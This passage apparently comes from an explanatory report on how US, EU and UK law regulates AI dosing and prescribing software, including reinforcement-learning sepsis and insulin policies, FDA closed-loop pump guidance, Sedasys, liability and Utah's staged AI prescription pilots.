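To meet the fourth test, developers should describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, which patients supplied the data, and which inputs are missing for the patient at hand. Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails even with a good description, because the professional is unlikely to have time to use the description. For example, the FDA would not regulate a tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from routine measurements, but would regulate the same tool if it predicted an event within 24 hours.

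### The sepsis adviser fails

The table applies the tests to the two forms of the AI Clinician.

| Test | Doses shown to a doctor | Doses sent to a pump |
|---|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | Probably fails, because it uses repeated monitor readings | Fails, because it uses a live sensor signal |
| Medical information | Passes for charted values and test results | Passes for charted values and test results |
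| Recommendation to a professional | Probably fails, because it gives one specific dose combination | Fails, because the pump acts without recommending anything |
| Independent review | Fails, because the decision is urgent | Fails, because nobody reviews the dose first |

A developer could try to keep the advisory version of the software from being classed as a device. Using only values that nurses had charted might help with the first test, although several blood pressures from one four-hour block still look like repeated measurements. The developer would struggle to claim that only one dose is clinically appropriate, because experts disagree about how to treat sepsis. A set-valued policy, which offers several acceptable doses, would fit the third test better. But the software would still fail the fourth test and count as a device, because a patient in septic shock can deteriorate within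 minutes.

Software that advises on less urgent decisions could be exempt from device regulation. One of the FDA's examples of exempt software interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several options for intravenous fluid. Software that suggests these options using a rule learned by reinforcement learning could also qualify, since the FDA accepts machine learning as a basis for recommendations if the developer explains it adequately.

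RL-DITR, the insulin adviser, falls between these examples. Doctors had hours to consider each recommendation, but the system used several glucose readings a day and gave a single dose as its output.

The exemption requires that doctors be able to review the advice, but it doesn't require evidence that they do so well. The FDA says only that some developers may need usability tests. In the experiments with the AI Clinician, explanations had no measurable effect on the doses doctors chose, so a clear account of an algorithm may satisfy the fourth test without improving their judgement. Exempt software can also reach hospitals without the FDA checking the off-policy evaluation behind it. Congress allowed the government to withdraw the exemption, after notice and a period for comment, from software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

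### Hazards of a pump that controls blood pressure

A different FDA document, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), covers devices that automatically adjust a bodily variable using feedback from a sensor. Its examples include systems that change fluid or vasoactive drug rates in response to blood pressure, as an automatic version of the AI Clinician would.

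The guidance divides the causes of hazards into three groups, relating to the patient, the device and its users. Suppose a pump adjusts norepinephrine to keep mean arterial pressure at 65 mmHg. Patients differ in their response to the drug, and one patient's response can change as an infection worsens. A sedative may also lower the pressure. The developer has to estimate the range of such effects, including the worst plausible cases, and show that the controller can handle them.

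Developers also have to identify where the device departs from current care. A doctor adjusting norepinephrine may consider lactate, urine output and the colour of the patient's skin as well as blood pressure. If the pump uses blood pressure alone, developers have to account for the missing information in their risk analysis.

Device hazards include noisy signals, delays, broken connections and inaccurate sensors. In intensive care, a fluid-filled tube often connects the patient's artery to a pressure sensor on a pole, level with the heart. If a nurse raises the bed by 20 cm and leaves the sensor where it was, the reading rises by about 15 mmHg. A true pressure of 55 mmHg then reads as 70, and a pump automatically delivering a drug to raise blood pressure reduces the dose. A nurse who sees 70 on the monitor may notice that the sensor is too low, but the pump will keep reducing the dose. The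 FDA warns that a sensor accurate enough for use on its own may not be accurate enough to control a device.

The third group concerns the staff who supervise the device. They may check it less carefully as they come to trust it, lose track of the patient's condition, or forget how to adjust the drug by hand. The FDA considers such errors hard to predict before realistic use, so it recommends that clinical studies record what users do when faults occur and when the device enters its fallback mode. Human factors testing can deliberately produce some of these faults while nurses work in a simulated ward.

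### Testing the controller and handing back control

The FDA describes three ways to test a closed-loop device with mathematical models. Engineers can analyse the equations, run an entirely virtual trial, or connect real equipment to a simulated patient (hardware-in-the-loop testing). The last method can reveal problems that a virtual trial misses, such as a pump that takes 40 seconds to start after a command.

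These tests are useful only if the patient model is credible, and sepsis has no accepted simulator like the one for insulin. If developers fitted the patient model to the same confounded records as the policy, the policy could pass because both contained the same errors.

The guidance also addresses a problem with using rules from one setting in another. If a clinical study adjusted an infusion once an hour and the device will adjust it more often, the developer should examine the effects of the faster schedule. The AI Clinician learned from data divided into four-hour blocks, so a pump that applied its policy every minute would make 240 decisions for each one in the training data.

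The FDA asks developers who use machine learning to describe the model, its training and the patients in the data, and advises them to discuss their test plans with the agency. It gives no specific recommendations on the machine learning itself, so a company can't look up how much evidence it would need for a learned vasopressor policy.

If the pump loses the pressure signal, the obvious fallback is to hold the current norepinephrine rate and sound an alarm, because stopping the drug could be fatal. But the current rate may be wrong if the signal was drifting before it disappeared. If the device can detect when the drift began, a safer design might return to an average of the rates from before then.

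The nurse who answers the alarm takes over a treatment that the pump may have run for six hours. The FDA uses the term "exit criteria" for the information a device gives at this point, which covers the state of the patient and the device and what the device has delivered. A message that says only "Signal lost" isn't enough. For example, if the pump has tripled the norepinephrine in the past 20 minutes, the nurse needs to know at once, since that may mean the patient is bleeding. Matching entrance criteria apply to starting automatic treatment, and the display has to show which mode is active.

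Like the insulin controllers, a pump of this kind would need marketing authorisation from the FDA. Prescribing law would still determine who may order the drug.

### Sedasys and the cost of supervision

In 2013, the FDA approved Sedasys, an automatic sedation machine made by a Johnson & Johnson company. It delivered propofol during examinations of the bowel and upper digestive tract. It monitored the patient's breathing and oxygen level, and prompted the patient through an earpiece to squeeze a handset. It reduced or stopped the drug if it detected signs of oversedation, but only a clinician could raise the dose. Engineers wrote its rules, and it didn't use RL.

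A device that can automatically lower the dose but not raise it suits propofol in a healthy patient, who will usually wake within minutes if the drug is stopped. The same design would be dangerous with norepinephrine, because a lower dose isn't always safer.

Today's Medical Developments (2013) reports that the approval covered only minimal-to-moderate sedation for two kinds of endoscopy, in adults in the two healthiest of the anaesthetists' standard categories of physical status. The approval also required an anaesthesia professional to be immediately available. The FDA's outside advisers had earlier supported approval on condition that the label required a three-person team to be present, according to The Gray Sheet's *J&J's Computer-Assisted Sedation System Gets FDA Panel Nod*.

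Even with such conditions, approval took years. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013) records that the agency granted expedited review in April 2008, its advisers voted in May 2009, and approval came in May 2013. The FDA rejected the application before eventually approving it. The Gray Sheet's *FDA To Re-Open J&J's Rejected Sedasys PMA Without Dispute Panel Input* reports that the company appealed, then withdrew the appeal when the agency agreed to reconsider.

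Johnson & Johnson stopped selling Sedasys in 2016 after weak sales. Anaesthetists had opposed it, and many doctors who perform endoscopies preferred deeper sedation than it was allowed to give. The conditions of approval also reduced the potential saving, because an anaesthetist had to be on call. In an invented example, an anaesthetist in the room costs $400 per procedure and the machine costs $150. If one anaesthetist is on call for four rooms, the cost per procedure is 400/4 + 150, or $250, which saves $150. With two rooms, the cost is $350 and the saving is $50. With only one room, the cost is $550, which is $150 more than without the machine.

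Sedasys shows that a device can meet the regulator's conditions for automatic treatment and still fail because those conditions remove much of the reason to buy it. A sepsis pump would face a similar problem. If a nurse has to stay close enough to take over within minutes, the hospital saves little labour, so the developer would have to show that patients do better with the pump. Sedasys provides less evidence about long-term safety, since FDA records list both required post-approval studies as terminated.

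### Updating a policy after approval

Approval covers a particular version of a device. In November 2015 the makers of Sedasys asked the FDA to approve a change to how its software handled disturbances in the oxygen signal. The FDA approved the change 86 days later, according to beudamed's *P080009 S011*. An RL policy retrained every week would go through 12 versions in that time.

In 2022 Congress added section 515C to the federal device law, which lets the FDA approve some changes to a device in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one. The manufacturer must state in the plan which changes it covers, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. The device must stay within its intended use.

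A plan for the norepinephrine pump might allow monthly retraining on data from new patients. It could keep the inputs, the target pressure and the maximum dose fixed, and require the company to keep the old version unless the new one passed a set of tests. It probably couldn't allow the company to add a second drug or extend the pump's use to children, since those changes would alter the intended use.

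An approved controller can adapt to one patient by estimating during treatment how strongly the patient responds to norepinephrine and adjusting the dose by a method that the FDA has reviewed. Retraining changes that method, so the old evidence may not apply to the new one.

The hardest part of the plan would be the test for each new version. Old records usually can't show whether a sepsis policy improves survival. The device's own records show exactly why the pump gave each dose, which removes the confounding caused by doctors' unrecorded reasons. But if the pump always gives the same dose in a given state, its records contain no information about other doses in that state. Comparing doses requires varying them, and choosing doses at random for patients in shock is an experiment that needs its own approval. The Duke researchers had such approval for their stimulation study.

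Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a bad policy will pass. If every monthly candidate is worse than the current policy and each has a 5% chance of passing its test, the chance that at least one passes within a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. A good plan would need stricter tests, fewer updates, or a gradual release that starts with a few patients.

A policy that changes after every dose fits poorly into this regulatory system, because nobody could test each version before it treated someone. Change control plans make periodic, tested updates easier, but continuous learning at the bedside remains mostly infeasible.

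### The FDA's 2026 pilot and its paper on generative AI

In 2026, the FDA began a pilot for digital health devices and separately asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. The pilot accepts AI devices but isn't specifically for generative AI.

The FDA's official notice, *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025), says the agency expects to choose up to about ten American manufacturers in each of four areas: early heart, kidney and metabolic disease; established forms of those diseases; chronic musculoskeletal pain; and depression or anxiety. Participants can offer their devices through a Medicare programme that pays for measurable improvements in health. The FDA may agree not to enforce its requirement for authorisation before marketing, or its rules on experimental devices, informed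 consent and ethics boards.

In return, manufacturers collect data on patients' results, share them with the agency and later apply for ordinary authorisation. FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* states that the relief doesn't cover use outside the Medicare programme.

The agency announced the first participant, the glucose monitor company Dexcom, in July. *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* (Becker's Behavioral Health) lists three more by August 21. SonderMind offers an app for depression and anxiety, and Limbic offers an AI voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy. Cadence's HypertensionOS helps doctors and nurses adjust blood pressure drugs, so it is the closest of the four to a dosing adviser. Nothing in the FDA's or Becker's descriptions suggests that any of them uses RL.

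FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether selected devices are effective for the uses in the pilot. Without a comparison group, the data may not show whether they are. For example, if a patient whose blood pressure averages 150 joins after an unusually high reading of 160, the next reading will probably be lower even if the software does nothing.

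Neither form of the AI Clinician could join the pilot, which requires outpatient treatment under a clinician's supervision and excludes devices with a potential for serious risk to patients.

FDA published its generative AI paper in August and asked for views on how to assess risk, evaluate devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. It received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper assesses risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports this approach but wants it refined. The paper creates no new route to market, but independence and seriousness of error would also be suitable measures for learned dosing rules. The existing exemption sorts those rules mainly by their inputs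 and by whether a professional can review them.

### European device classes

The EU's Medical Device Regulation places devices in classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of increasing risk. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. The class is IIb if a decision based on the software could cause serious deterioration in a person's health or lead to surgery, and III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration.

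A wrong vasopressor dose can kill, so software that advises on sepsis treatment would probably be in class III in Europe, even if a doctor approves each dose. Europe has no counterpart to the American exemption for software whose advice a professional can review. A doctor's review may still count as a safeguard in the manufacturer's risk analysis.

The pump version is also in class III, but under Rule 22, which covers treatment devices with a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how the device manages the patient. The rule lists closed-loop systems as an example. Class III products generally need a clinical investigation in people, and an independent organisation called a notified body must assess them before sale.

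Advisory software and an automatic pump for sepsis are therefore in the same class, but a clinical investigation of the pump would have to test doses that nobody approved. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the regulation, including Rule 11, so the class of advisory software may change.

### The AI Act's duties and dates

The EU's AI Act adds further requirements for high-risk AI systems. A system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs assessment by a notified body. Both forms of the AI Clinician would meet that definition.

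Their provider would have to manage risks throughout the product's life, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation, and design the system to log events automatically. It would also have to give users clear instructions and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under the training data requirement, an RL developer who averaged blood pressure over four-hour windows would need to consider whether the resulting records still showed what doctors had reacted to.

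For systems that keep learning after sale, the Act has a provision similar to the American change control plan. If the provider specified a change in advance and the original assessment covered it, the change doesn't count as a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment. Providers also have to guard against feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later training data.

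Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that match its risks, autonomy and setting. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret, ignore or override its output. They must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state.

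Article 14 does not require a doctor to approve each dose. A nurse supervising several pumps might satisfy it if alarms, staffing and training made timely intervention realistic. For norepinephrine, simply switching off the infusion would not be a "safe state", so the stop button would have to start a fallback mode. It is less clear whether a device could comply if it runs while its only overseer sleeps. The article's reference to autonomy and setting leaves room for automatic safeguards, but regulators and courts have not established how much these can replace an attentive person.

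The article also sets no measure of effective oversight, so it is unclear whether stopping 83% of unsafe doses, the rate in the simulated ward, would be enough.

These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator, gives the new dates:

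| High-risk systems | Duties now apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | December 2, 2027 |
| Products under the laws listed in Annex I | August 2, 2028 |

FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, says medical devices are in the second group and that their previous date was August 2, 2027. The delay doesn't affect the Medical Device Regulation, which already requires risk management and clinical evidence.

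### The United Kingdom

Device law in Great Britain still rests on regulations from 2002, which follow older EU directives, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's device regulation. Under the 2002 regulations, some advisory software falls into class I, and the manufacturer can declare compliance without an outside assessment. A pump that delivers drugs in a potentially hazardous way is in class IIb, and software that drives a device takes the device's class. Connecting advisory software to such a pump so that it controls the dose could therefore move the software from class I to class IIb.

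The UK has no general equivalent of the AI Act. Its device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, has planned reforms that would put more software into higher risk classes. It also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which developers and regulators work through the problems of particular AI devices before wider use.

### Who is liable for a dose

Suppose a doctor plans to give a patient 0.10 micrograms/kg/min of norepinephrine, and the software recommends 0.50. If the doctor follows the recommendation and the patient is injured, an American court would normally ask whether a reasonably careful doctor would have given that dose. The recommendation is relevant evidence but not a complete defence. The patient might also sue the manufacturer, for instance on the ground that timing errors in the training data made the software unsafe. The manufacturer could reply that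 it had warned the doctor and that the doctor made the decision.

A doctor who rejects the advice and gives an ordinary dose is in a stronger legal position today, because ordinary practice largely defines reasonable care. That could change if trials showed that the software saved lives and most hospitals adopted it. The system's log would then show that the doctor had refused better advice, so a recorded reason for the refusal would matter.

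This gives doctors an incentive to accept advice that matches usual practice and reject advice that departs from it, which protects patients from a bad system but removes much of the benefit of a good one.

If the doctor never sees the recommendation, who is at fault may depend on why. In shadow mode, researchers deliberately hide it, so the doctor can hardly be blamed for not following it. But the researchers may later find that the software had correctly warned of a fatal dose, so the study plan should say whether anyone will watch for such cases and when they may intervene. If a hospital uses the software for real care and a faulty display hides the warning, scrutiny would shift to the hospital and the companies that supplied or installed the system.

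With an automatic pump, a doctor may not make any decision at the time of the dose. A claim could instead concern the doctor who chose the device for that patient, the nurse who missed an alarm, the hospital that gave one nurse too many pumps to watch, or the manufacturer. As with insulin pumps, the device's records would be essential evidence.

American law can make an injured patient's claim against a device manufacturer difficult. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state-law claims over the safety of devices that have passed premarket approval, the strictest FDA review. Claims can survive if they rest on a breach of the federal requirements. Manufacturers of devices cleared by comparison with an existing product generally don't have the same protection. A patient injured by an automatic pump with premarket approval could therefore have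 only a narrow claim against the manufacturer, even if no doctor was careless and there is nobody else to sue.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly covers software. An injured patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court may consider its ability to keep learning. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Each country's own law still governs claims against doctors and hospitals.

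In the UK, NHS bodies normally bear the cost of their employees' negligence. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but it is uncertain whether software sold by itself counts as a product. A claim is easier to bring when the software is built into a pump, because the patient can claim that the pump is defective.

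## Utah's trials of prescribing by AI

The FDA decides which medical devices companies may sell, but each American state decides who may prescribe drugs. Utah has temporarily waived parts of its licensing law so that AI systems can authorise prescriptions. The systems that renew prescriptions are conversational AIs that ask patients about their health and apply clinical guidelines to the answers. Another, for acne, combines a questionnaire with a face scan. None of these systems is an RL dosing policy, but they are relevant here because Utah plans to withdraw doctors' review in stages and has published many of the conditions for each stage.

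The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, runs the programme. It can relax a state rule for one company for up to 12 months if the agency that regulates the profession consents, and it can extend that period.

### How a renewal works

Doctronic, which runs an online health assistant, was the first company to take part. Its contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), was signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title. The state announced the programme on January 6, 2026. Doctronic's AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

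Suppose a woman needs more of her blood pressure tablets. She proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle, and the software checks Surescripts, a prescription information network, for newer prescriptions. If her doctor doubled the dose last month, the record won't match the bottle, and the software sends her case to a Doctronic physician. Otherwise the AI asks whether the drug is working, what else she takes, and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or the laboratory tests she was due. It then either approves the renewal or refers her to a physician.

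The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI issued the renewal and can also refer it to a physician. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

The contract lists more than 160 drugs. Insulin, lithium and methotrexate, which need close monitoring, aren't among them. But the list includes apixaban, which prevents clots and can cause serious bleeding, and glipizide, a diabetes tablet that can cause dangerously low glucose. The state later removed two drugs: flecainide, a heart rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms, and butalbital, a headache drug that can cause dependence. Butalbital had been listed even though the state had said that the system would not handle addictive substances.

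Legion Health has a similar agreement for psychiatric drugs, with tighter limits on which patients qualify. Patients must be stable and under a psychiatrist's care, with no psychiatric hospital stay in the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. A case goes to a clinician if there are signs of suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

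### Withdrawing review in stages

In each programme, doctors first approve every prescription before it reaches the pharmacy, then review every prescription afterwards, and finally review only a sample.

| | Doctronic renewals | Legion psychiatric renewals | Nolla acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before dispensing | First 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions per drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients, with two doctors per case |
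| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to 500 patients |
| Sample afterwards | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |
| Agreement with doctors needed to advance | No figure in the contract | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |

The change to Doctronic's first stage is an improvement. Under the original rule, 250 renewals, mostly of allergy and cholesterol tablets, could have ended advance review for apixaban too. Now each group of drugs must complete the stage separately, and the office must approve its move to the next one.

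Doctronic reports to the state every month how many requests its AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed with each kind of decision, and what users complained about. It must also report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient who bleeds on apixaban and goes to a hospital with no connection to Doctronic may never appear in those reports.

### The physician named on the prescription

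Every prescription carries the name of a licensed physician, who may have approved only the protocol and never seen the patient's case. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes this physician as accountable and the licensing standards for such professionals as "untouched". But in the Doctronic contract, the state's licensing division agrees not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a physician whose only role is to be the named prescriber. A patient can still sue the physician, but the threat of professional discipline is much weaker than usual.

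The office also says that companies must insure themselves or carry malpractice insurance that covers harm involving AI. The Doctronic contract signed in 2025 has no such clause, so the requirement may come from a later amendment.

### The first new prescriptions

In October 2026, Nolla Health announced that Utah had authorised its app, Nolla Derm, to issue initial prescriptions for acne. This goes further than renewing a prescription, because the AI assesses the condition and chooses the drug. After an intake questionnaire and a five-angle face scan, the app scores the acne's severity and selects from eight approved topical treatments, according to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026). Nolla's chief executive says the treatments' side effects are limited to local irritation or dryness. The app must block or refer anyone who has severe acne or is under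 18, pregnant or breastfeeding.

According to the state, the doctor's role changes by stage. In the first stage, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, the app issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews all of them afterwards, once a week. In the third, physicians review at least 10% each month, plus any case with a reported adverse event or a clinical disagreement, so as many as nine in ten prescriptions could go out without a doctor ever seeing them. TechSpot's headline describes prescribing "without direct human oversight", and WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) states that doctors must still review every case, but each is right about only part of the programme.

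ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives different intervals, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes a company schedule that matches the state's. To advance, Nolla must also have no serious adverse events and get the state's written approval. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

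Any serious adverse event in this programme must be reported to the regulators within 24 hours, and the app then returns to full physician review. The state has also approved prescription renewals by August AI and an exercise programme for pelvic floor problems from Expect Fitness. Neither had begun by early October. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that all three new programmes could eventually run without human review.

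### Results so far

The fullest public account of results is *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an undated update by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy from about three months after launch. Physicians were still approving every renewal, so the update contains no evidence about the AI acting alone. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Where the AI and the physicians disagreed, Doctronic itself rated the risk to the patient, and no rating was higher than "minor-to-moderate". The update doesn't give the number of renewals or how often the physicians agreed with the AI.

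An outside team that tried to manipulate the system found potential vulnerabilities. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, and that hard stops prevented the system from dispensing controlled drugs. The office had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had put off measuring most outcomes until later stages. It had heard anecdotally that people liked the round-the-clock service and the choice of languages.

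No later results appear to be public. Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026, and it is unclear whether the state has extended it.

Both companies quote high rates of agreement from before their Utah programmes. Nolla's figure is over 96%. For Doctronic, Deseret News (2026) reports 99%, which matches a company study of 500 urgent-care video visits whose authors include its chief executive. The AI's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99.2% of those cases, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%, so in at least 18% of cases the plans counted as aligned although the diagnoses differed. This may be reasonable, since a cold and mild sinusitis often call for the same advice, but it makes alignment a loose measure of agreement. The study also tested diagnosis of new complaints, while the Utah system decides whether to continue a drug.

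### What a high agreement rate can hide

Suppose doctors would refuse 5 of every 1,000 renewal requests. Software that approved everything would agree with them 99.5% of the time and would probably pass both of Legion's thresholds, yet it would miss every request that should have been stopped. The share of the doctors' refusals that the AI also caught is a more useful measure. The state can calculate it while doctors review every case, but it will have few refusals to work with. At that rate, there would be one or two in the first 250 requests.

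Sampling makes such errors harder to find. If the software wrongly approves 5 renewals in a month, a 10% random sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one of them. A 5% sample has about a 23% chance.

The stages also include too few patients to rule out rare harm. Even if no patient in a group of 250 has a serious reaction, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%. For the 100 patients in Nolla's first stage, it could be as high as 3%. This uncertainty matters less for skin creams than for blood thinners.

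Agreement can also be high because the reviewer sees the AI's conclusion first, or because neither has a fact that matters. For example, a woman whose blood pressure has risen without symptoms will tell the AI that she feels well, and the physician who reads her answers will also approve the renewal. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that Doctronic can't measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, while a pharmacist can.

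Access to the patient's ordinary medical record would fill some of these gaps. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to require it, and compares its advantages with the limited information on which American clinicians often renew prescriptions. That comparison is fair for judging whether the AI is worse than current practice, but a doctor's office that renews a prescription without checking the record can still open it when something looks odd, which an AI without access can't do.

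### The medical board and the case for access

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises on the licensing of physicians, opposed the Doctronic programme. In a letter of April 20, 2026, it complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). According to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*, 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter, which strongly recommended suspending the programme. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), and the programme continued. The board still wanted it halted in July, according to Constantin's *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026).

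The dispute seems to have changed how the state approves new programmes. A working group of the board now meets regularly with the AI office and comments on proposals, and outside evaluators will vet future proposals. The office says the board is well placed to point out where supervision is weak.

Supporters argue that many patients would otherwise not get timely care. In its proposal, Doctronic says that all but five Utah counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county, and argues that delays in renewing prescriptions contribute to missed medication. A renewal costs $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, compared with $39 for one of Doctronic's video visits. Nolla charges from $4.99 a month. The AI office's director, Zach Boyd, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that using the health workforce efficiently was "a huge concern".

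The argument is strong for a patient who would otherwise run out of blood pressure tablets, but weaker for one who would have seen a doctor and had their blood pressure measured. It therefore matters which kind of patient uses the service, and agreement rates don't show this. The state could find out by randomly offering some patients the AI and others the usual route, then comparing missed doses, blood pressure and hospital visits. None of the published plans includes such a comparison.

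### H.R. 238 and the FDA

Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal law, which allows pharmacies to dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". Utah tries to meet this requirement by putting a physician's name on every prescription. Whether that is enough when the physician approved only a protocol remains untested.

Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, in January 2025. The bill would let AI count as a practitioner if a state statute authorised it to prescribe the drug in question and the FDA had approved, cleared or otherwise authorised it as a device. It wouldn't require any state to allow AI prescribing, and it sets no standard of evidence beyond the FDA's.

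The House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee, and it doesn't appear to have moved since. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

The second condition is stricter than anything in Utah's published rules. The Doctronic contract leaves it to the company to obtain any federal permission it needs, and the AI office states only that its agreements don't interfere with the FDA's authority. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether the FDA had authorised it before the programme began. The federal exemption for advisory software would be hard to claim once the AI sends prescriptions to a pharmacy by itself.

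### Would staged review work for a dosing policy?

Utah's stages measure whether an AI does what doctors would have done. That is a sensible goal for renewals, where an AI that only matches a careful doctor would still be useful because it is faster and cheaper. But a learned sepsis or insulin policy can improve on doctors' doses only by differing from them, so one that met a 98% agreement threshold could offer little improvement. Developers of such a policy would need a trial that measures patients' outcomes.

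Reviewing decisions afterwards also works only if the review comes before serious harm. A physician who finds a mistaken 90-day renewal after a week can phone the patient, who will have taken only a few tablets. Software that set an insulin infusion every hour would make 168 decisions between weekly reviews, and one bad dose could cause dangerously low blood sugar the same night. For such software, Utah's second stage would have to be supervised automatic treatment.

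Hospitals could more easily copy the practice of advancing one group of drugs at a time. A hospital could let software make small insulin changes in stable patients while doctors still approved larger ones, and require separate evidence for patients with kidney disease. The rule that full review resumes after a serious event would be harder to copy. A patient can wait a day for acne cream, but a hospital using automatic norepinephrine pumps would need enough staff on duty to take over every infusion at once.
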